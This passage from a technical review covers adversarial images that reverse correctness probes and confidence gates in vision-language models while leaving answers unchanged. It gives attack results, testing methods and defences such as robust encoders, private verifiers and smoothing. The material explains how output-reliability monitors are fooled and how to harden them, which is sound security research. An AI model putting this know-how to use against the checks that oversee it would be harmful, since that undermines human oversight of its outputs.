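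Neither test measures whether the probe can detect that an image has been altered. That would be a much stronger claim, as Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a system either answers correctly or raises an alarm on any image within 8/255 of an ordinary photograph, and raises no alarm on the photograph itself. Given an image altered by at most 4/255, one could search all images within 4/255 of it for one that raises no alarm. The search can succeed because the original photograph is in that range. Every image in the range is also within 8/255 of the original, so any answer given without an alarm must be correct.

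The detector would thus give us a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255, although the search would be far too slow to use. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. A claim that a probe flags nearly all perturbed images deserves the same suspicion.

### Why robustness to noise is weak evidence

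Corruption tests can easily miss the worst image within the perturbation budget because they don't search for it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

The difference is easiest to see in the probe's logit s, the weighted sum before the function σ turns it into a probability. An image x is a long list of colour values, here scaled from 0 to 1. The gradient ∇ₓs contains one number for each value, which tells how fast s changes when that value changes. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the logit is approximately the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its colour value:

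Δs ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ

No δᵢ can be larger than the budget ε in either direction. The sum is therefore largest when every term has the same sign and every value changes by the full ε, which gives the first-order bound

|Δs| ≤ ε·‖∇ₓs‖₁

where ‖∇ₓs‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the general version of this bound for a classifier's loss.

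A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the average absolute gradient is 0.001, the absolute gradients sum to about 150.5. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst-case perturbation moves the logit by about 4.7. An answer with a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88 would drop to a logit of −2.7 and a score of 0.06.

Now suppose each colour value moves by the same 8/255, but up or down at random. About half the terms are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. If all the gradient entries are about the same size, the typical change in the logit is

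ε × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.012

which is nearly 400 times smaller than the worst case. Even the largest drop in 10,000 random trials would be only about 0.05, leaving the score at 0.88. A probe can therefore pass every one of those trials and still fail badly on an adversarial image whose pixels change by exactly the same amount.

Larger images may make this worse. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in many standard networks before training, the sum of absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of input values. In their experiments, the pattern persisted after training, though strong regularization weakened it. If it also held for a VLM and its probe, going from 224×224 to 448×448 pixels would double the worst case to about 9.4.

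### Where the linear approximation breaks down

The bound assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the budget, but in a deep network it can change considerably by the time the pixels have moved 8/255. If the average absolute gradient rose to 0.002 elsewhere in the budget, the logit could move by up to 9.4 rather than 4.7. A reliable bound would have to use the largest sum of absolute gradients anywhere within the budget, which is very hard to compute for a VLM. In the image classifiers that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested, the linear term seemed to account for most of the damage, but this may not hold for a probe deep inside a VLM.

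The true worst case can also be smaller than the estimate, because a black pixel can't get darker and an answer-preserving test excludes any perturbation that changes the answer.

A gradient of zero is the most misleading case. Yao and colleagues' gate takes a majority vote of five networks. A tiny change in the image usually changes no votes, so the gradient of the vote count is almost always zero, and so is the linear estimate of how much the count can change. But a slightly larger change in the image could flip one network's vote and with it the gate's decision. The tester should examine the individual networks' scores as well as the final vote.

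### What makes a result credible

The test has to target the probe being evaluated. Carlini and colleagues consider standard attacks with default settings insufficient, because researchers tuned them against other systems. A weak attack can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is. Kopetzki and colleagues found that two of their classifiers detected perturbed images better under a simple one-step attack than under a stronger one.

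Several checks can reveal that the search for adversarial images is too weak. Allowing larger changes to the image should never make the attack less successful, and allowing very large ones should make the probe fail completely. Doubling the search effort should barely change the results. The targeted search should also do more damage than random noise or adversarial images made for another model. If it doesn't, the search is probably too weak, and the probe may be less robust than it looks.

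A tester who runs several searches should score each item by its worst outcome across them. Suppose two searches each reverse the gate's decision on 50 of 100 answers, with no overlap. Reporting either search alone gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tried both would succeed on all 100 answers.

To measure how much of the fall in AUROC comes from ordinary fragility, the tester can apply benign changes to the same images as controls: random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, a shift of a few pixels, and mild compression. If AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.80 on these controls and to 0.30 on the adversarial images, most of the fall is specific to the attack. If it falls to 0.35 on the controls, the probe is fragile even without an attack. Even small shifts can change a VLM's answer, so the tester also needs to collect new answers and correctness labels for the controls.

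The tester should generate every answer again from the saved image file, because saving rounds the colour values and may undo part of the perturbation. In an answer-preserving test, the new answer must match the old one in full, so the old label still applies. If the answer has changed, it needs a new label, and an automatic judge that works well on ordinary answers may be unreliable on answers produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels of text that language models produced under attack, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance at recognising harmful output. The sample included only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful, so it probably makes the judges look worse than they would on all outputs. Judging whether a sign says "50" is also much easier than judging harm. Still, people should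 check a sample of the labels from attacked images as well as clean ones.

A search can succeed or fail partly by luck, so the tester should repeat it with at least three random seeds and report the spread. The tester should also choose images at random rather than pick ones that look fragile. *Corrupted but Correct* found that a texture-based measure from earlier work on image classifiers did not predict which images were vulnerable in a VLM.

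The test should also report results separately for attackers who know which answers are right and attackers who don't. A person who forges a receipt knows the true total, so they can choose to raise the probe's score only when the model gets the total wrong. Results for this kind of attacker give the upper limit on the damage. An attacker without that knowledge can still lower every score. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* gives the example of such an attack on a system that decides whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis.

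AUROC doesn't change if an adversarial image lowers all the probe's logits by the same amount, because the answers stay in the same order. But if every logit fell by 4.7, a gate with a threshold of 0.6 would accept only answers that originally scored above 0.994. The tester should report the shares of right and wrong answers accepted at the original threshold alongside AUROC.

Finally, the paper has to account for every item. Suppose a test includes 500 wrong answers, of which the gate normally accepts 50. The search gets another 200 past the gate and fails on the remaining 250. The wrong-accept rate under attack is 250/500, or 50%. If the tester drops the 250 failures as "unsuccessful attacks", the rate becomes 100%. The tester should keep items on which the search fails, with their original images and scores. In an answer-preserving test, the tester has to remove items whose answers change,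 but the paper should report how many were removed and how many of them the model originally answered correctly.

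## What adversarial images do to the score

In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues reported what appears to be the only published answer-preserving test of correctness probes in VLMs. They used the same four models and three benchmarks as in their transfer results. On the altered images, the probes ranked nearly every wrong answer above nearly every right one.

For each of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the researchers took 500 right and 500 wrong answers. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. An altered image counted only if the model, given the saved file, produced exactly its original answer. When the search found no harmful image, the answer kept its original score. By a standard measure of perceptual distance, the changes were about as large as those from cropping two pixels off an image and resizing it, but a careful viewer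 could see them in a minority of images.

Labelling errors can't explain the results, because the automatic judge agreed with a person on 99% of 300 sampled answers and never marked a wrong answer as right.

The study covered seven reliability signals:

- output confidence
- P(IK) and SAPLMA, the two hidden-state probes from the transfer tests
- two versions of CCPS, which measures how stable the answer is under small changes to the hidden states
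- FULL, which combines individual signals
- COUPLED, a probe restricted to the part of the hidden state most closely tied to the choice of answer

Seven signals on 12 pairs give 84 results in total.

### The ranking reverses

On unaltered images, the median AUROC of the seven signals was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. On the altered images, it was 0.09 or lower for every model and benchmark pair. Of the 84 individual results, 83 fell below 0.5, and all 84 fell below the answer prior, which predicts correctness from the answer text alone.

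These are the AUROCs of the two hidden-state probes on altered images. The attacker knew which answers were right in the columns marked "labels" and had to guess in the others.

| Model | Benchmark | P(IK), labels | P(IK), no labels | SAPLMA, labels | SAPLMA, no labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-2B | GQA | 0.021 | 0.293 | 0.017 | 0.288 |
| | VQAv2 | 0.028 | 0.438 | 0.008 | 0.344 |
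| | POPE | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Molmo2-4B | GQA | 0.009 | 0.390 | 0.013 | 0.316 |
| | VQAv2 | 0.046 | 0.377 | 0.039 | 0.358 |
| | POPE | 0.000 | 0.311 | 0.000 | 0.264 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | GQA | 0.009 | 0.351 | 0.007 | 0.303 |
| | VQAv2 | 0.015 | 0.377 | 0.020 | 0.331 |
| | POPE | 0.000 | 0.315 | 0.001 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-3-12B | GQA | 0.100 | 0.442 | 0.074 | 0.422 |
| | VQAv2 | 0.086 | 0.461 | 0.102 | 0.408 |
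| | POPE | 0.004 | 0.388 | 0.009 | 0.336 |

On unaltered images, both probes averaged about 0.78. Against a knowledgeable attacker, P(IK) averaged 0.027 and SAPLMA 0.024. At those values, the probes scored the wrong answer above the right one in about 97% of pairs.

The probes' general sensitivity to image changes explains very little of this drop. With Gemma on GQA, random changes of the same size lowered P(IK)'s AUROC by 0.028 and SAPLMA's by 0.017, while the adversarial images lowered them by 0.69 and 0.73.

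The ranking reverses so easily because right and wrong answers have fairly close scores. On LLaVA-OneVision and GQA, P(IK) averaged 0.35 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a right answer's score falls by 0.18 and a wrong one's rises by 0.18, the wrong answer in a typical pair then scores higher. Where the search succeeded, it moved P(IK) by an average of 0.45.

An AUROC near zero is much worse than one of 0.5. Suppose a model gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and a gate accepts the 50 with the highest scores. If the AUROC is 0.5, the gate accepts about 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Accuracy is then 80%, the same as with no gate, and the only harm is the 50 refusals. If the score is fully reversed, with an AUROC of 0, the gate accepts all 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones, so accuracy falls to 60%. Raising the threshold makes accuracy even worse, because if the gate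 accepts only 20 answers, all of them are wrong.

Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would then fail on unaltered images, and an attacker who learned of the change could push scores the other way.

The near-zero figures come from the worst case, in which an attacker knows which answers are right, alters every image, and keeps the most damaging image from several searches for each answer. A milder version used one image per answer, made to target the signal being tested. Among pairs with the same answer, the AUROC then fell from about 0.80 to 0.15 for P(IK) and 0.14 for SAPLMA, so both signals still usually scored wrong answers above right ones.

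### When the attacker has to guess

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know which answers are right and pushes the probe's high scores down and its low scores up. They tried this only with P(IK) and SAPLMA, which had separate data for deciding what counts as a high score. All 24 AUROCs fell below 0.5, to between 0.26 and 0.46.

The more accurate the probe, the more it helps this attacker. Suppose 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones score above a cutoff, and the attacker can swap the answers above the cutoff with those below it. Among pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 56% then have the right answer below the cutoff and the wrong one above it. The opposite is true of 6%, and in the remaining 38% both answers are on the same side. If those count as ties, the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which is one minus its original value.

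By that reasoning, a complete swap would have left both probes at about 0.22 on average. The measured averages were higher, at 0.37 for P(IK) and 0.33 for SAPLMA, presumably because the attacker couldn't move every score far enough. That is much less damage than an attacker with labels can do, but a gate using these scores would still favour wrong answers.

### The one exception

COUPLED on Molmo and POPE had an AUROC of 0.520 on altered images, the only result above 0.5. Splitting the AUROC into pairs with the same answer and pairs with different answers helps explain why. Same-answer pairs made up 52.5% of the total, and their AUROC was 0.567. For the other pairs it was 0.467, so

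A = 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.520

For InternVL on POPE, the share of same-answer pairs was almost the same, 49.8%, but COUPLED's AUROC on them fell to 0.002. The results differ because of how far the attacker could move the scores. Each answer has a range of scores that the attacker can reach without changing the answer. If the ranges for a right and a wrong answer overlap, the attacker can rank the wrong answer above the right one. The ranges overlapped in 99.8% of same-answer pairs with InternVL, but only 36% with Molmo.

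The large share of same-answer pairs on POPE also raised the total AUROC. On VQAv2, that share was only about 5% for Molmo. A 5% share with the same two AUROCs as on POPE would have given a total of 0.47, below chance.

COUPLED may be harder to move because it uses directions in the hidden states that help determine the answer. A large change along those directions tends to change the answer, which the test doesn't allow. The changes that reversed other signals were mostly along other directions, with less than 1% of the squared change in the hidden states lying along the eight directions most closely tied to the answer.

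This exception isn't much use to a builder. The 0.520 has a 95% interval of 0.483 to 0.557, so it is consistent with chance, and it is below the 0.587 that the answer text alone would give. Even on unaltered images, COUPLED reached only 0.671 here, compared with 0.819 for P(IK).

### Did the model itself become less sure?

The model's confidence in its answer may have dropped, in which case the score should have dropped too. The test keeps the most likely token the same, but that token's probability can change. If the probability of "50" drops from 0.90 to 0.51 and the rest goes to "60", the model still answers "50", but a lower confidence score seems reasonable.

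To examine this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also limited how much the model's probabilities could change at each token of the answer. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With their looser limit of 0.2, the probability of "50" could fall from 0.90 to about 0.62 if "60" held the rest of the probability. With their tighter limit of 0.05, it could fall to about 0.78.

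Under the looser limit, SAPLMA's AUROC still fell below 0.5 for all 12 model-benchmark pairs, to between 0.06 and 0.46. On average, 62% of the original drop in AUROC remained. Under the tighter limit, 36% remained, and only four of the 12 results were below 0.5. Three of those were Gemma's, at 0.16 to 0.30, and the fourth was 0.487. These tests used only 100–150 answers per pair, so small differences from 0.5 mean little.

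Changes in the model's own uncertainty therefore seem to explain part of the effect, perhaps a large part for three of the models, but they are a poor explanation for Gemma. Under the looser limit, Gemma's sampled answers differed from the originals no more than two sets of samples on unaltered images differ from each other, yet 83–93% of the drop remained.

The size of the effect also depends on how firmly the model must prefer its answer. In one analysis, each answer token had to lead the runner-up by a fixed margin, and in 39% of cases no harmful image met this condition. For Molmo on POPE, the scores of only 377 of 1,000 answers could be changed, so at least 24% of the right–wrong pairs would have kept both original scores, and an AUROC of 0.000 would be practically impossible. The headline figures must therefore come from the looser rule, which requires only that the text of the answer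 stay the same. The AUROCs under the stricter rule would be higher.

The looser rule is the relevant one for a gate, because a gate forwards the text of the answer no matter how narrowly the model chose it.

### Long answers

A longer answer is harder to keep exactly the same, since a change to any token disqualifies the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used prompts that asked for reasoning to get answers with a median length of 77–97 tokens. Molmo already tended to write longer answers than the other models. Because every long answer was different, there were no same-answer pairs. These are the AUROCs before and after the attack:

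| Model | P(IK) | SAPLMA | Output confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 | 0.515 → 0.082 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 | 0.552 → 0.351 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 | 0.540 → 0.184 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 | 0.627 → 0.331 |

The probes' scores stayed at 0.58–0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision but fell to 0.38–0.43 on Molmo and Gemma. The researchers could not explain the difference. It doesn't follow model size, training for reasoning, typical answer length or how sensitive a model's probabilities are to small changes in the image. A strong correctness signal doesn't guarantee resistance either, since probes fitted at the end of the answer found a usable signal in all four models, though it was somewhat stronger in the two that resisted.

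The resistance could partly reflect a weak search. For every model, the median share of candidate images that kept the whole answer the same was 3.23%, or one in 31, so the search may have had just one usable image for a typical answer. But the probes did fail on Molmo and Gemma under the same restriction, and on InternVL the search still pushed output confidence down to 0.082.

Even if the resistance is real, it has limited practical value so far. The probes were trained on short answers, and their AUROCs on long ones were only 0.60–0.70 before the attack. A gate with an AUROC of 0.62 lets through many wrong answers even without an attack. A more useful test would be to train probes on long answers and then repeat the search with more effort.

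### What happens to a gate

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also built a gate on FULL, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. They used the same threshold for altered images. In their first test, the images were altered to change output confidence, not the gate's score.

The worst result was for InternVL on POPE, where 84.8% of wrong answers went from refused to accepted. The paper's introduction describes this figure as a share of the wrong answers the gate had previously refused, but an appendix defines it as a share of all wrong answers. If no wrong answers went from accepted to refused, the gate accepted about 86% of all wrong answers by the introduction's description and 95% by the appendix's definition. It accepted only about a fifth of right answers.

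Accuracy among accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182. Half the answers in this test set were wrong, but InternVL normally answers 89.5% of POPE questions correctly. Correcting for this difference multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 8.5, which raises the accuracy from 0.182 to about 0.65. This is still much worse than the 0.895 an operator would get by accepting every answer.

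The table gives accepted accuracy on POPE at each model's normal error rate:

| Model | No gate | Gate, unaltered images | Gate, images aimed at confidence | Gate, images aimed at the gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.895 | 0.961 | 0.654 | 0.428 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.881 | 0.973 | 0.944 | 0.828 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.878 | 0.964 | 0.729 | 0.560 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.855 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.437 |

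Images aimed at output confidence made the gate worse than no gate for 8 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. The gate still helped for Gemma on all three benchmarks and for Molmo on POPE. Images aimed at the gate itself made it worse than no gate for all 12 pairs. A builder who tested Gemma's gate only with images aimed at output confidence would have wrongly concluded that it was fairly robust.

A different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The attack also lowered accepted accuracy at the two looser thresholds tested. It raised the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.30 to 0.80, averaged over 60 combinations of signal, model and benchmark. A random score would get about 0.50 on this balanced data.

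The table gives accuracies for the case where the attacker alters every image. If someone forges only one receipt in a thousand, the gate's overall accuracy will hardly change, and a weekly audit would probably miss the forgery. But the chance that the gate accepts a wrong total on the forged receipt could rise from 10% to around 90%, if the gate were as vulnerable as InternVL's on POPE.

### The earlier result on image classifiers

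Galil and El-Yaniv had already demonstrated this weakness in 2021 in simpler systems, classifiers that assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. They changed pixel values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the limit in the VLM study. Nearly all of EfficientNet's 20% most confident predictions were then wrong, although its accuracy stayed at 77.67%.

The attack raised the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.069 to 0.553. At the same accuracy, the area would be about 0.558 if every wrong prediction ranked above every right one, so the attack made the ranking almost as bad as possible.

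They also tested SelectiveNet, a classifier with a component trained to decide when to abstain, which makes it the closest of their systems to a correctness probe. In one version, images that targeted the classifier's ordinary confidence raised the error rate among accepted predictions from 0.67% to 8.29%. These images did slightly more harm than images aimed at the abstention component.

Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, extended the work to attacks that make image classifiers overconfident, underconfident or as badly calibrated as possible. These attacks worked on both convolutional and attention-based classifiers, again without changing the predictions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues added evidence that the problem also affects hidden-state probes and models that write whole answers.

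### How far the VLM result reaches

The attacker in the VLM study needed full access to the model, which is realistic for an open-weight model but much less so for a closed one. Galil and El-Yaniv did considerable damage to image classifiers using other models as stand-ins for the target. For EfficientNet, the area under the risk-coverage curve rose to 0.301, with pixel changes averaging about 7/255.

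The same approach barely worked between VLMs. Images made for Gemma or LLaVA-OneVision lowered the AUROC of output confidence by 0.44–0.76 in that model, but by at most 0.05 in any other. Khanmohammadi and colleagues didn't report this test for hidden-state probes. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) found similarly weak transfer when trying to spread out VLMs' next-token probabilities. Images made for some models increased this spread in unseen ones by only about 10% when the allowed changes were small, and by 65% when they were unlimited. An attacker without access to the model may therefore need much more visible changes or a better method than these studies used.

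The attacker also needed a new perturbation for each image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied one fixed perturbation to every image, it did almost no more harm than random noise of the same size, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.024. Large-scale attacks therefore take more computation, but an expense system is still vulnerable to someone who submits a single forged receipt.

Attackers who only want the system to defer have an easier task. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-pixel border that an attacker can put around any image to lower a VLM's confidence. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the border cut the average probability Gemma4-E2B assigned to its answer from 0.87 to 0.04. It also lowered a repeated-sampling score, the average overlap in wording between sampled answers, from 0.55 to 0.30. Similar borders on road signs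 might make a car defer at every sign, though nobody has shown that they would still work after being printed and photographed.

The border result is only indirect evidence about self-consistency as a correctness signal. Liu and colleagues did not require the answer to stay the same, and they did not measure whether right answers still scored above wrong ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not target repeated-sampling signals. Self-consistency might be harder to attack than a probe because the attacker has to shift the answers across many samples, or it might fail in the same way. This question is still open, so builders can't assume that sampling is a safe fallback.

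The largest VLM in the answer-preserving test had 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models. The four models also differ in too many ways to tell whether size helps. There appears to be no independent replication or published reply yet. Khanmohammadi and colleagues have released their code and a sample of 300 items with original and altered images, answers and scores, so others could check part of the result without repeating the search.

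## Judging defences and second checks

The probes that ranked wrong answers above right ones had no protection against altered images. A builder could train a probe on such images, use a more robust vision encoder, use a second model to check the answer, or preprocess or screen images before they reach the VLM. Several of these defences appear strong when tested against attacks that ignore them but fail against attacks designed to get past them, so results from the second kind of test should count most.

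### Adversarially trained probes

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained new probes for all 12 pairs of model and benchmark, with a penalty for scores that the image can move:

loss = ordinary loss + β × average largest change in the score

For each question, the penalty uses the largest change in score across a set of altered images that leave the VLM's answer the same. A larger β makes the probe steadier. Before running the tests, the researchers set a standard for success. On unaltered images, the probe had to beat the answer text alone by a small margin, and on altered ones its AUROC had to exceed 0.55. No probe met both conditions on any of the 12 pairs. These are the AUROCs on POPE from one training run:

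| β | Gemma-3-12B, unaltered | Gemma-3-12B, altered | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, unaltered | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, altered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.865 | 0.061 | 0.818 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.059 | 0.828 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.103 | 0.827 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.385 | 0.768 | 0.544 |

Gemma's probe lost most of its value on ordinary images and still tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones on altered images. LLaVA-OneVision's probe came closest to the standard. At the highest β, it averaged 0.755 on ordinary images and 0.536 on altered ones over three runs. This was a loss of only about 0.05 on ordinary images, and the ranking no longer reversed on altered ones. But the probe still scored below the answer prior, which gets 0.597 on the same questions and stays the same when an alteration doesn't change the answer. On all 12 pairs, the best trained probe did worse than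 the answer prior on altered images.

More training might help, because for 11 of the 12 pairs the researchers used a weaker search for altered images during training than in the final test. But the exception, LLaVA-OneVision on VQAv2, averaged 0.517 on altered images, no better than the closest case.

Training a linear probe to resist altered images is difficult because the model is frozen. The probe's logit is w·h + b, where h is the model's hidden state, so an altered image that shifts h by Δ changes the logit by w·Δ. Training the probe can't reduce Δ. It can only put less weight on the directions in which Δ is large, and the probe then loses whatever information about correctness those directions carried.

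Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong answers. Right answers average 2 higher on the first number and 0.5 higher on the second. The adversary can shift the first number by 2 in either direction, but the second by only 0.1. A probe with weights (2, 0.5) has an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary images and 0.09 on altered ones. A probe that uses only the second number has an AUROC of 0.64 on ordinary images and 0.58 on altered ones. It is much harder to fool, but it does not separate right from wrong answers very well even on ordinary images.

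The algebra doesn't require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A probe could have both if it used a direction that carried a strong signal and hardly moved. Khanmohammadi and colleagues looked for one by building a probe from the directions that moved least, but the probe was no longer accurate enough on ordinary images to be useful. In these four models, such a direction either doesn't exist or is hard to find.

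### Sturdier vision encoders

Retraining the vision encoder could shrink Δ itself, so results for frozen models don't show how well retraining would work. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not study it. Other groups have retrained encoders, but they measured whether the VLM still answers correctly, not whether a reliability score still ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

The approach that takes the least compute is to retrain the encoder alone and put it back into an existing VLM. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, did this with CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained it to give an altered image nearly the same features as the original encoder gives the unaltered one, and to keep those features closer to the image's own caption than to the most similar wrong caption. Across four sets of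 questions about images, average accuracy rose from 0.4% to 24.5% on images altered by up to 4/255, but fell from 55.3% to 47.5% on unaltered images.

That average includes a much larger loss on text in images. Accuracy on TextVQA fell from 45.3% to 25.2% on unaltered images, which would rule out this encoder for reading receipts and road signs.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that keeping a new encoder compatible with the old one limits how robust it can become. They instead took encoders that other researchers had trained on altered images at web scale, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them. The table gives average accuracy on the same four kinds of question, with changes of up to 8/255:

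| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unaltered | Altered, standard search | Altered, stronger search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP encoder | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE, a retrained CLIP encoder swapped in | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with altered images in LLaVA's own training | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

FARE loses nearly half its apparent robustness under the stronger search, while the web-scale encoder loses about a fifth. The web-scale encoder also keeps most of the ability to read text, scoring 39.0% on unaltered TextVQA images against 42.9% for the original. Training on altered images does not remove the need for a good encoder, though. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 36.5% and accuracy under the stronger search stayed at zero.

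They also measured how far the visual features move, which is more relevant to a probe. The cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images was 0.53 with the ordinary encoder and about 0.95 with their most robust model. Smaller movements should limit how far an adversary can push a probe's score. But the robust model's accuracy still fell from 49.4% to 30.2%, so small movements can do a lot of harm. These images were also altered to change the model's answer, not a probe's score.

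The nearest evidence about confidence concerns CLIP as a classifier, where it picks the label whose text best matches the image. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that altered images often made CLIP less accurate and less uncertain at the same time. They treat each label's similarity to the image as evidence and define uncertainty as

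C / (total evidence + C)

where C is the number of labels. They then retrained the image encoder so that an altered image gives a similar pattern and amount of evidence to the original. Uncertainty became better calibrated under attack and again rose on altered images. The attacks they describe aim to change the label, so an adversary who aims at the uncertainty itself might still succeed.

The missing experiment is to train a new correctness probe on the hidden states of a LLaVA with a web-scale robust encoder, using labels for that model's own answers, and then run the answer-preserving test. Even partial success would be informative, because an AUROC of 0.65 on altered images would beat every probe tested so far.

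### Asking a second model

A verifier is a separately trained model that receives the image, the question and the answer, and judges whether the answer is right. An image that an adversary prepared against the first model may have little effect on the second. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this with their four VLMs, using each as the verifier for three combinations of answering model and benchmark. The adversary always had full access to the answering model. These are the verifiers' average AUROCs:

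| Images and adversary's access to the verifier | All 12 pairs | Nine pairs without Molmo as verifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered images | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| Altered, no access | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Altered, sees accept-or-refuse decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Altered, sees scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Altered, full access | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The second column is the better guide to the worst case because a technical mismatch weakened the full-access search against Molmo. Molmo was also no better than chance on unaltered images for two of its three pairs.

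When the adversary has no access to the verifier, the verifier clearly beats the answering model's own score, which was around 0.05 on the same images. The 0.571 may understate how well the verifier does in this case, because the test appears to have kept the more harmful of the original and altered scores for each answer, and an adversary who can't see the verifier couldn't make that choice. This may also be why the result is slightly better for the defender when the adversary sees the verifier's decisions.

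Even so, a verifier with an AUROC of 0.571 is a weak filter. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that passes 10% of wrong answers would pass only about 15% of right ones. The AUROC of 0.655 on unaltered images would raise that to 24%. Hidden-state probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.78 on the same benchmarks. The verifiers here were general-purpose VLMs with at most 12 billion parameters, and a larger or specially trained one could do much better.

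A better verifier should also be harder to fool. The verdicts that did not flip were mostly those with the highest initial confidence. For the strongest pair, the answers whose verdicts held were on average seven times as far from the decision boundary as those whose verdicts flipped. An operator should therefore look for a verifier that is confident as well as accurate on ordinary images.

These results give an operator a good reason to keep the verifier private by running it on separate servers and never returning its scores. Seeing the scores was enough for the adversary to bring the average AUROC below 0.5. The decision is harder to hide, because a person who submits a receipt soon learns whether the system accepted it, but seeing decisions alone helped the adversary little in this test.

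A defence that relies on keeping the verifier secret is still fragile. If the verifier is a popular open-weight model, an adversary can download the likely candidates and prepare an adversarial image for each. The study didn't measure how well that would work. A verifier is at least easier to replace than a probe, because another company's model will have quite different internals. An adversary might also be able to work out the verifier's behaviour through queries, depending on how many attempts the system allows and how much each reply reveals.

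### Re-encoding and smoothing

Saving an image again as a compressed JPEG discards fine detail, and with luck it discards the alteration too. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how much of the adversary's control over the P(IK) probe's score survived five such treatments, and how many of the VLM's own answers each one corrupted. The table gives medians:

| Treatment | Control over the score that remains | Answers corrupted |
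|---|---:|---:|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 48% | 17% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 68% | 16% |
| Blur | 71% | 11% |
| Resizing and cropping | 78% | 8% |
| Fewer colour levels | 96% | 13% |

Halving the adversary's control may not be enough. For LLaVA-OneVision on GQA, if the adversary could still move scores by 48% of the usual amount, a right answer's score would fall by about 0.22 and a wrong answer's would rise by as much. Together, these shifts would reverse the average gap of 0.35 between right and wrong answers. These figures are also favourable to the defence, because the adversary did not account for the treatment when preparing the images.

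A related defence adds random noise to the image. Malik and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA's accuracy on altered images from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered ones. The gain persisted when the adversary knew that the system added noise, but not when the adversary had full knowledge and adapted to the defence. They therefore recommend noise only where the adversary lacks full knowledge.

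Smoothing goes further by averaging the result over many noisy copies of the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied it to SAPLMA, the probe on the last token of the answer, and tested it both ways:

| Model and benchmark | Noise level | Unaltered | Adversary ignores smoothing | Adversary accounts for it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-OneVision, GQA | 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, GQA | 0.16 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
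| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | 0.16 | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, GQA | 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

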